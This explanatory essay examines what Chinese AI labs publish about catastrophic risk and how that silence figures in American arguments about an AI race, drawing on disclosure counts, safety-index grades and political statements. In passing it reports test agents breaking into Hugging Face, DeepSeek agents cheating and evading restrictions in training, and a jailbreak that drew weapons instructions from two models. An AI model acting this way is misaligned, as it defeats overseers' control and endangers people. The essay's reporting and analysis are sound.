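# What Chinese AI labs' silence on safety shows, and how it is used in American arguments about an AI race

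## The argument from silence in outline

China's leading AI companies publish very little about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Leading American companies publish a good deal more. Some people in American policy debate see this difference as a sign that Chinese developers do not take the risk seriously. They infer that China will not slow down, and conclude that the United States cannot safely slow down either.

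The reasoning here combines two familiar arguments. An argument from silence concludes that something is not so because someone did not say it. The race argument holds that the United States must not slow or restrict AI development because China would then overtake it. People make either argument without the other, and a good reply to one often doesn't answer the other.

### The labs and their models

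China has nearly 1,000 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count reported in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The argument from silence concerns the makers of only a handful of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, chose nine companies when it reviewed what the leading Chinese developers disclose about safety, and The Indian Express lists them in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet firms. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are younger and build models as their main business. In this debate, "Chinese frontier labs" refers roughly to these nine, sometimes with a newcomer such as the phone maker Xiaomi. Some are better known abroad by the names of their models, which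 include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. The newsletter Interconnects ranks DeepSeek first among Chinese labs for its contributions to open AI.

The nine compete with one another and work in several cities. Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. On the *Chinese AI* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he placed Moonshot and Baidu in Beijing, MiniMax in Shanghai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Tencent in Shenzhen. He also thought that technology and policy circles in these cities have closer ties than Silicon Valley has with Washington, so firms' views on policy may vary less. This partly justifies treating "the Chinese labs" as a group, though they differ more on safety than the phrase suggests.

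Many of the Chinese labs' best-known models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases some of its flagship models this way, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

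This matters for safety because a company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model after release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues on these grounds that a developer must find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing its weights. However, outside researchers can test an open-weight model even if its maker has published nothing about its risks, so a lab's silence rarely leaves the public with no information.

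### What American labs publish

Most of the contrast is in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. For example, it might commit the company to hold back any model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The more detailed ones include dangerous-capability tests, which examine whether the model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or can act outside human control. An outsider with both documents can compare a model's results with the company's own threshold, provided the company set a measurable one.

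For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. The index criticizes existing safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have a framework, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai do not.

The difference between Chinese and American labs is not clear-cut. Mistral, a French company, has no published framework either and received the lowest score. The American company xAI has a framework, but the panel failed it and ranked it below Z.ai and Alibaba. No company scored higher than a C+. The Future of Life Institute connects the latest round of fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so conscience is not the only reason American labs publish. As The Indian Express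 points out, the leading American labs publish safety reports for some of their major launches, and SemiAnalysis offered no American figure to compare with its Chinese one.

### Five things that pass for silence

In this debate, public silence means that a lab has published no statements, frameworks or test results on catastrophic risk. That alone doesn't show what the lab does in private. People also use the word "silence" loosely, for at least five different things.

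One form of silence is publishing no test results. SemiAnalysis counted a safety disclosure only if it could match a specific published result to a named model, and it found one for 31 of 857 releases. General assurances did not qualify. DeepSeek, for example, says it carries out safety assessments and red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, but that gives an outsider no result to check. Results can also exist without reaching the public in usable form. CAICT, a research institute with links to the Chinese government, has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but it anonymises most of the results it reports, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

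A lab can publish safety test results without publishing a safety framework, or the reverse. Test results describe an existing model, while a framework is a promise about future ones. Alibaba has no framework, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models are to misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend.

Sometimes the silence people notice is a lack of public warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Americans used to such warnings may find it telling when a Chinese chief executive doesn't warn about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. But many companies test their products even though their executives never give such warnings, and some executives who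 do give them still weaken their own companies' safety commitments.

A lab may also decline to comment when someone asks. The Future of Life Institute e-mailed a 35-question survey to nine companies in April 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Declining to answer seems somewhat more informative than never raising a subject, because the question gave the lab an occasion to speak. How much more informative it is depends on who asked and what the lab stood to gain by answering.

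Finally, some Chinese figures openly reject the concern, or seem to, so their views don't have to be inferred from silence. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected the idea of slowing down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. This is an objection to those companies and does not address the danger itself. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". In the same remarks, he allowed for restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

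China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed the American call for a slowdown as a reaction to Chinese competition. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also reports that Chinese standards officials warn that AI may go beyond human control. Much of the Chinese commentary rejects a slowdown without denying the risk. Most of the commentary comes from officials, academics and state media, who do not speak for the labs.

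Z.ai has been open about safety in some ways and silent in others. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a safety framework. It has not published one, though it did answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. However, Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Tang Jie, also of Z.ai, has named superintelligence as the company's goal, so the signature alone does not show that Z.ai is more cautious.

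DeepSeek has no framework, did not sign at Seoul, and did not reply to the survey. But Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it the most forthcoming of the Chinese labs about how its agents cheat and evade restrictions during training. Agents are AI systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a DeepSeek paper that calls agent behaviour "untrustworthy".

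### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning from silence to American policy runs as follows.

1. Chinese labs publish almost nothing on catastrophic risk.
2. A lab that took the risk seriously would publish.
3. So these labs do not take it seriously.
4. If the labs do not take it seriously, China will not slow down.
5. If China will not slow down, the United States must not.

Hardly anyone states every step of the argument. The host of The Cognitive Revolution describes policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff from frontier labs, where people took for granted that "China will never slow down their AI development" or that "China doesn't care about AI safety". People who start from these claims skip the evidence about publications. The Korea Times columnist objects to an even shorter version, which holds that if Silicon Valley does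 not build these systems, someone else will, probably China.

Some versions of the race argument have no premise about safety. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, reconstruct one to attack it: DeepSeek has shown that China can match the best American models, and the first country to build smarter-than-human AI will dominate the other, so the United States must race harder. Someone who believes this could learn that every Chinese lab runs excellent safety tests and still see no reason to change their mind.

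Each step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. The claim that Chinese labs publish almost nothing can be checked against the public record. It may be true of safety frameworks but not of technical papers, in which several labs admit to problems with their agents.

That a serious lab would publish is a claim about incentives as much as attitudes. Chinese rules of 2025 oblige companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities and, as Colville notes, do not require them to tell the public, so a careful lab might do most of its talking to its regulator. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its own reliance on public information makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. If serious labs always published, a silent lab would certainly not be serious. If they only tend to publish, silence is evidence of some strength or other, and the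 standard measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio:

P(silence, if the lab does not take the risk seriously) ÷ P(silence, if it does)

Chinese labs' silence on safety would be strong evidence of carelessness if careless labs kept quiet much more often than careful ones. If the ratio of these two rates were near 1, the silence should not change anyone's view of whether the labs are careful.

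The labs' preferences alone don't show whether China would slow down, because the government could hold back labs that want to move faster or push labs that would rather wait. A chip shortage could slow even a company that has no interest in safety. "Slow down" is also ambiguous, since China might refuse to slow down alone but agree to do so together with the United States.

The conclusion goes from a forecast about China to a recommendation for Washington, which requires further premises about what the United States stands to lose. Goldstein and Salib think the recommendation is backwards, because the closer the two countries are, the more likely each is to lose and the more reason both have to call off the race. The size of the American lead also matters because a country that is well ahead can slow down somewhat and stay in front. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar,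 put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the pacing debate

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". The next month a network of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) observes that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk. The American mood shifted in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into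 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an open letter, covered in Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked for control over the pace of development. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, and that Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later China's foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). That same month China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, as recorded in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Also that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for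 notifying each other of incidents. Chinese developers meanwhile released 16 models in one month. By early December, when Kanchwala reported on the Hong Kong forum, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear.

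## Who uses the argument in the United States, and what they infer

Few prominent Americans base arguments on the Chinese labs' silence about safety. Politicians who oppose slowing down usually say that the winner of the race will dominate, or that China would not match American restraint, and they seldom mention what Chinese companies publish about safety. Those who cite missing safety tests are mostly writers and researchers worried about catastrophic risk, and they tend to want an agreement between the two countries.

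### People who cite missing safety tests

The clearest example comes from December 2025, when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model. Shakeel Hashim found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's system card. He wrote in Transformer, the AI policy newsletter he edits, that this raised questions about whether China takes AI safety "as seriously as some say". He thought it strengthened two American arguments. One is that if dangerous models will exist anyway, an American company can question why it should hold back its own. The other is that the United States has a reason to deny China advanced chips if China won't act responsibly.

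Hashim called the first of these effects unfortunate and concluded that international agreements on AI safety had become more urgent. He also conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. His reasoning is weakest where he generalizes from DeepSeek to China, since one company's system card reveals little about the other labs and less about the government. Hashim set out the inference most clearly, but he later co-wrote a paper criticizing the American story of an AI race, so he does not accept the policy that others might draw from it.

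Some AI safety researchers make a related argument but address it to Beijing. They want the Chinese government to require dangerous-capability tests and published safety frameworks, which they think would serve its stated goal of managing AI risks in advance. One researcher who works on Chinese AI regulation doubts that American leaders will believe Beijing's speeches about safety while every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. The researcher thinks a binding Chinese rule at least as strong as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks, might help bring Washington back to negotiations. The same researcher has heard an anonymous claim that DeepSeek privately tests for dangerous capabilities, and sees less than a one in five chance that it runs tests of the highest current standard.

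In this version of the argument, silence does damage even if the labs are careful. If DeepSeek tested every model thoroughly in private, American leaders would still have only Beijing's word for it. However, the prediction assumes that American leaders judge China by how its labs behave, and most of them publicly give other reasons for their judgments.

Tests of Chinese models have raised similar doubts about Beijing. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how staff at the China Media Project, a research group, got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making weapons and explosives. They used a type of jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. The result is better evidence about the safeguards than the labs' silence is, because it doesn't depend on what the companies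 choose to publish. But it is weaker evidence about the labs' attitudes, since a lab may find the weakness in testing and release the model anyway, or try to fix it and fail. The China Media Project used the result to argue against following China's lead on international AI governance, which is a separate question from whether the United States should race.

Some people also assume, without citing evidence, that China will never slow down. On The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz described a Berkeley conference where people made this assumption. He says people use such assumptions to justify fast scaling schedules, military partnerships and export controls on chips. Labenz, who has never visited China and claims no expertise on it, thinks the burden of proof should fall on anyone who uses claims about China to defend their own apparently reckless plans.

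### What officials and politicians say

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, who said after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that the model showed "the race was very competitive". He thought President Trump was right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI because the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks's evidence was the quality of DeepSeek's model. He raised the question of Chinese restraint but did not mention DeepSeek's safety practices.

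Vice President JD Vance based his case on the nature of China's government and others like it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his warning at that year's Paris AI summit about "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon, and his advice to European allies not to partner with such regimes. It also quotes a statement from a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" that the way to beat China "is to outrace them in innovation" rather than impose European-style rules.

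Hearings in 2026 were also mostly about the American lead. *US must act quickly to counter China’s growing tech progress, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) reports that in July analysts urged Washington to slow China's momentum and speed up American technology or fall well behind. At a Senate hearing in June, both parties supported keeping America's lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). But fear of China was also used to support more safety measures. *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026) describes lawmakers from both parties warning that the country could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI.

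In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) bases a detailed case for worrying about China on price and adoption. The paper comes from the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a composite index of benchmarks. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong worries that cheap, open Chinese models will spread around the world and that the United States will lose its influence over technical standards. Excellent safety tests from Chinese labs might make this problem worse, because foreign customers would have one less reason to hesitate.

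Others worry about what China may be hiding. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios in June 2026 that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". He thinks a strong private model could exist even though there is no public one. People who argue from silence about safety take the lack of public tests as a sign that there are no private ones. Someone could hold both views, but they would need to explain why they interpret silence differently in the two cases. One possible explanation is that labs and armies have more reason to hide capabilities than precautions.

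### President Trump on slowing down

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether AI needed stricter regulation or slower development. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accused "a lot of negative forces" of exaggerating the risks, though he accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology. He also said that Beijing had been "very fair with us" in recent years. His argument rested on staying ahead of China, not on Chinese companies being reckless.

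The next day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he also said restrictions would benefit China.

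Trump therefore reaches the argument's conclusion without using its earlier steps. If the danger is a hoax, a Chinese lab makes no mistake by ignoring it and can't be faulted for its silence. He objects to slowing down because of the value of winning and the current American lead.

Other Republicans took up the same theme that week. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, relayed Reuters reports of their remarks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

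Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came closer to saying outright that China will not slow down. At a Politico event on 16 September, he called the idea that China would copy American limits out of respect for their altruism "extremely naive and extremely dangerous", MeriTalk reports. He offered no evidence in the quoted remarks, and his claim concerns only limits that the United States adopts alone. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, argued at the same event for pausing the most advanced development and seeking an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". Guthrie's remark is a weak objection to such a treaty, which would not rely on altruism.

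The table sorts a selection of prominent statements by what each one rests on.

| Speaker and occasion | Claim | Step of the argument | What it rests on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Biden's order held back US companies "without asking whether China would do the same" | The US must not restrict its companies | China's capabilities | Transformer |
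| JD Vance, Paris summit, 2025 | "Hostile foreign adversaries" will use AI as a weapon | None directly; allies should not partner with such regimes | Nature of the regime | *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
| Participants at a Berkeley conference, 2025 | China will never slow down | China will not slow down | Nothing reported | The Cognitive Revolution |
| China Media Project, 2025 | China trails on basic safeguards | Beijing's safety claims are doubtful | Weak safeguards found in tests | Lingua Sinica |
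| Shakeel Hashim, newsletter, December 2025 | DeepSeek's missing tests cast doubt on China's seriousness | China may not take the risk seriously, which helps the case for racing | The lab's silence | Transformer |
| Ngor Luong, commission staff paper, March 2026 | The US risks losing users and influence over standards | The US could lose the contest | China's capabilities, prices and adoption | Luong |
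| Alex Stamos, interview, June 2026 | China may privately have models that are "really, really good" | The US lead may be smaller than it looks | Possible hidden capabilities | Axios |
| Donald Trump, Ireland, 13 September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | The US must not slow down | The US lead and the value of winning | A News |
| Mike Johnson, 15 September 2026 | A moratorium would cost the US its edge | The US must not slow down | Competition with China | Qi |
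| Brett Guthrie, Politico event, 16 September 2026 | Expecting China to copy US limits is "extremely naive" | China will not slow down | Nothing in the quoted remarks | MeriTalk |

Only Hashim's statement rests on silence. Hearing transcripts and committee reports may well show American politicians arguing this way too, but it does not appear to be the usual argument. None of these speakers cites a Chinese refusal to slow down, though a direct refusal from an official or a lab would be more relevant to their case than a missing system card.

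### How the idea of a race spread

Nearly all of this predates DeepSeek. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The history in Transformer traces how American companies used these fears from then until 2026. It draws on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper Hashim wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and Coleman Snell.

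Technology companies used the comparison with China early on to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Defence contractors used the same comparison to ask for military spending. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

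OpenAI's use of the idea also goes back to 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

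Under Biden, the race became a reason to restrict China's access to technology. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended more military spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account in which Biden's senior officials said privately that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

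The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed the policy. Several of its officials doubt that AGI is close. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Under that definition, selling chips to China looks more sensible than withholding them.

The testimony, advertisements and filings in this history are good evidence that companies promoted the idea of a race. It is harder to establish that the companies caused the policies. The history relies partly on donations, former employers and shared funders, which can show access to officials but not what changed their minds. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that the history says influenced Biden's policy. The newsletter discloses this. A company can also profit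 from a true claim, so the claim about China needs separate evidence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an earlier passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs two competitors trying to win, and he thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. The history in Transformer cites Chinese policy documents that support this. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim fits the government's plans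 better than the companies' ambitions.

### How defenders of the race framing can answer

People who believe in the race have seldom replied to this account directly, but their work contains several answers. One is that competition over adoption also counts as a race. On Sacks's definition, and on Luong's description of Chinese strategy, China competes by emphasizing applications. This answers the objection that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI, but it also makes a slowdown at the frontier less frightening, because a country that loses a few months of model development doesn't necessarily lose factories, customers or standards.

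Another answer is that China's present priorities may not last. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see AGI as important. Plans that omit AGI today are weak evidence against that prediction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who oppose racing, say only that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They think American policy could provoke such a race. Aschenbrenner's followers would say that China will race whatever America does. If China sped up after an American push, it would be hard to tell which side was right.

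The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats two AI races as real, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He writes that neither is under meaningful regulation, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement. He accepts the race as a fact and still regards it as dangerous.

The critics add that talk of a race changes China's behaviour. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant say that the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account of one meeting, but it describes a plausible way that Americans who make the race argument could cause some of the Chinese resistance they predict.

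### What people use the argument for

The argument's oldest use is to oppose regulation at home. In 2024 a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, gave much the same warning about a patchwork of state laws. Chinese labs' silence on safety would be an awkward premise for opposing regulation, because someone who criticizes DeepSeek for publishing no safety tests would struggle to explain why a law requiring American companies to test would be a mistake.

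Supporters of export controls have a different aim, and the labs' silence helps their argument more. If Chinese labs are careless, as Hashim's commentary suggests they might be, their access to advanced chips becomes a safety problem as well as a military one. Amodei has supported tighter controls for years, mostly on the ground that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia opposes the controls but also promises an American victory, saying that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

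Critics of Chinese models rely on safety arguments more than most others who use the race framing. According to NDTV, Anthropic and other American labs have warned about weak guardrails and cyber risks in open-weight releases, especially Chinese ones. NDTV replies that open-weight models from any country carry these risks. American labs and officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That complaint is about copying and would apply even if the copied model were perfectly safe.

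American companies also cite the race when they ask the government for help. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and connects it to every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the arms race framing gives American AI firms the backing of their own government and perhaps of many other governments.

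In September 2026, rejecting a slowdown became a central use of the argument, but even then some opponents of a slowdown gave reasons that did not depend on China. In his reply to Amodei, Sacks wrote that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down by themselves and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected Amodei of wanting regulation that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

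Some people on the other side use competition with China to argue for restraint. Casar says that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so pausing frontier development in the United States would slow China too. He is preparing a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The Chinese experts whom Qi cites conclude that both American camps want to contain China. They are partly right, since many supporters of a slowdown also want to preserve the American lead, but their conclusion does not fit Casar's proposal very well because his plan also includes a treaty between the United States and China. Casar, Trump, Amodei and Nvidia all defend AI policy by its effect on competition with China, and none of their arguments depends on the Chinese labs' silence.

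## What Chinese labs have and have not published

The claim that Chinese labs publish almost nothing about catastrophic risk is the first step of the argument and the easiest to check, though few American politicians rely on it. SemiAnalysis counted published safety results across hundreds of models from nine Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute looked in more detail at nine companies, but only three of them (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai) are Chinese. Both found that Chinese labs publish almost no tests for dangerous capabilities. The labs have been more open about some other topics, such as jailbreaks and training data.

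### The SemiAnalysis count

The SemiAnalysis count, published in October 2026, covers 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 were product models and 116 were research models. For each one, the researchers recorded its release date, its licence and whether anyone could download the weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

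A release counted only if the developer had published a figure or a substantive finding about that particular model. The finding could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of requests or dangerous capabilities.

The researchers found a qualifying result for 31 releases, or 3.6%. For nine of them, 1.1% of all the releases studied, the developer had published the result by launch, The Indian Express reports. The other 22 results came after launch, which for an open-weight model is too late to influence the decision to release the weights.

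The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. That leaves 13 releases in neither group, and Reuters does not explain why in its report on the count.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the 3.6% figure, because a release can count among the 31 with only a toxicity score, even if the developer published nothing about biological weapons. It also doesn't depend on how many minor releases SemiAnalysis included. However, the standard is strict, since a lab that published thorough cyber tests but nothing on biology would not meet it.

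### Why the 3.6% figure is hard to interpret

Many of the 857 releases are different sizes or versions of the same model, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's results to its variants. If a lab published careful tests of its flagship, its most capable model, and released eight smaller versions the same day without separate results, the count would show only one disclosure in nine releases, or 11%.

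Counting this way has some justification. A version trained further for programming, for example, might be better at cyberattacks than the general model it came from. But a smaller version is usually less capable than the flagship, so a missing report on it is less worrying.

Since 2023, developers have had to file public-facing generative models with Chinese regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyses more than 6,000 of these filings and notes that they generally track model families rather than individual versions. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both come under a single "DeepSeek" entry.

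Counting model families instead of releases could change the percentage a great deal. If the 857 releases belonged to, hypothetically, 150 families, and each of the 31 results came from a different family, about 21% of families would have a published result, nearly six times the reported share of releases. The share would be smaller if the results were concentrated in a few families.

The count also begins in 2021, before ChatGPT, when language models could do much less harm. Even in December 2025, when Hashim criticized DeepSeek in Transformer for publishing no safety tests of V3.2, he thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He still wanted DeepSeek to test it, but his argument for testing before release applies much more strongly to a new flagship than to an old research model or a small variant.

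SemiAnalysis warned against using each company's percentage to rank the companies on safety, because they name and divide their releases differently. It also said that when it found no result, this meant only that there was none in the material it had examined. Baptista, who reported the count for Reuters, states that it measures public disclosure, not whether the companies tested their models internally. The 3.6% figure is therefore not the share of Chinese models that developers have tested.

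The count shows that Chinese disclosure is rare, but not how much rarer it is than American disclosure, because there is no American figure to compare it with. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to every model size and variant from American companies such as Google and Meta, which have released many open models. The American share would probably be higher, but it could still be far below what the system cards for a few famous models suggest.

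### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, avoids the problem of variants by focusing on each company's flagship model. It also assesses Chinese and American companies by the same process, but it covers only three Chinese companies and leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

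The table gives the results for the three Chinese companies, along with the main evidence behind each grade.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | Published reports of dangerous-capability and outside tests |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | Scores on outside benchmarks, safeguards, incidents |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | Published policies and commitments |
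| Existential safety | F | F | F | Published strategies and research, internal controls |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and record |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | Disclosures, public statements, work on policy |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | Average of the six areas |

Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, where both received a C-, above Meta and xAI. DeepSeek's D- there equalled its best grade in any area. Current harms is the area that depends least on what companies choose to publish. Four of its nine indicators are scores on outside safety benchmarks, which researchers can run without the developer's cooperation. One reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. All three companies failed on risk assessment, where the main evidence comes from model cards, so even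 a good test could not raise the grade if it was unpublished.

Z.ai and Alibaba, then, got low overall grades partly because they disclose little. That explains less of DeepSeek's grade, because its models also did much worse than most on the benchmarks. But the benchmarks mostly test things like refusals, honesty and resistance to misuse, and a model can do well on them and still help someone plan a cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute itself treats them as a minimum standard.

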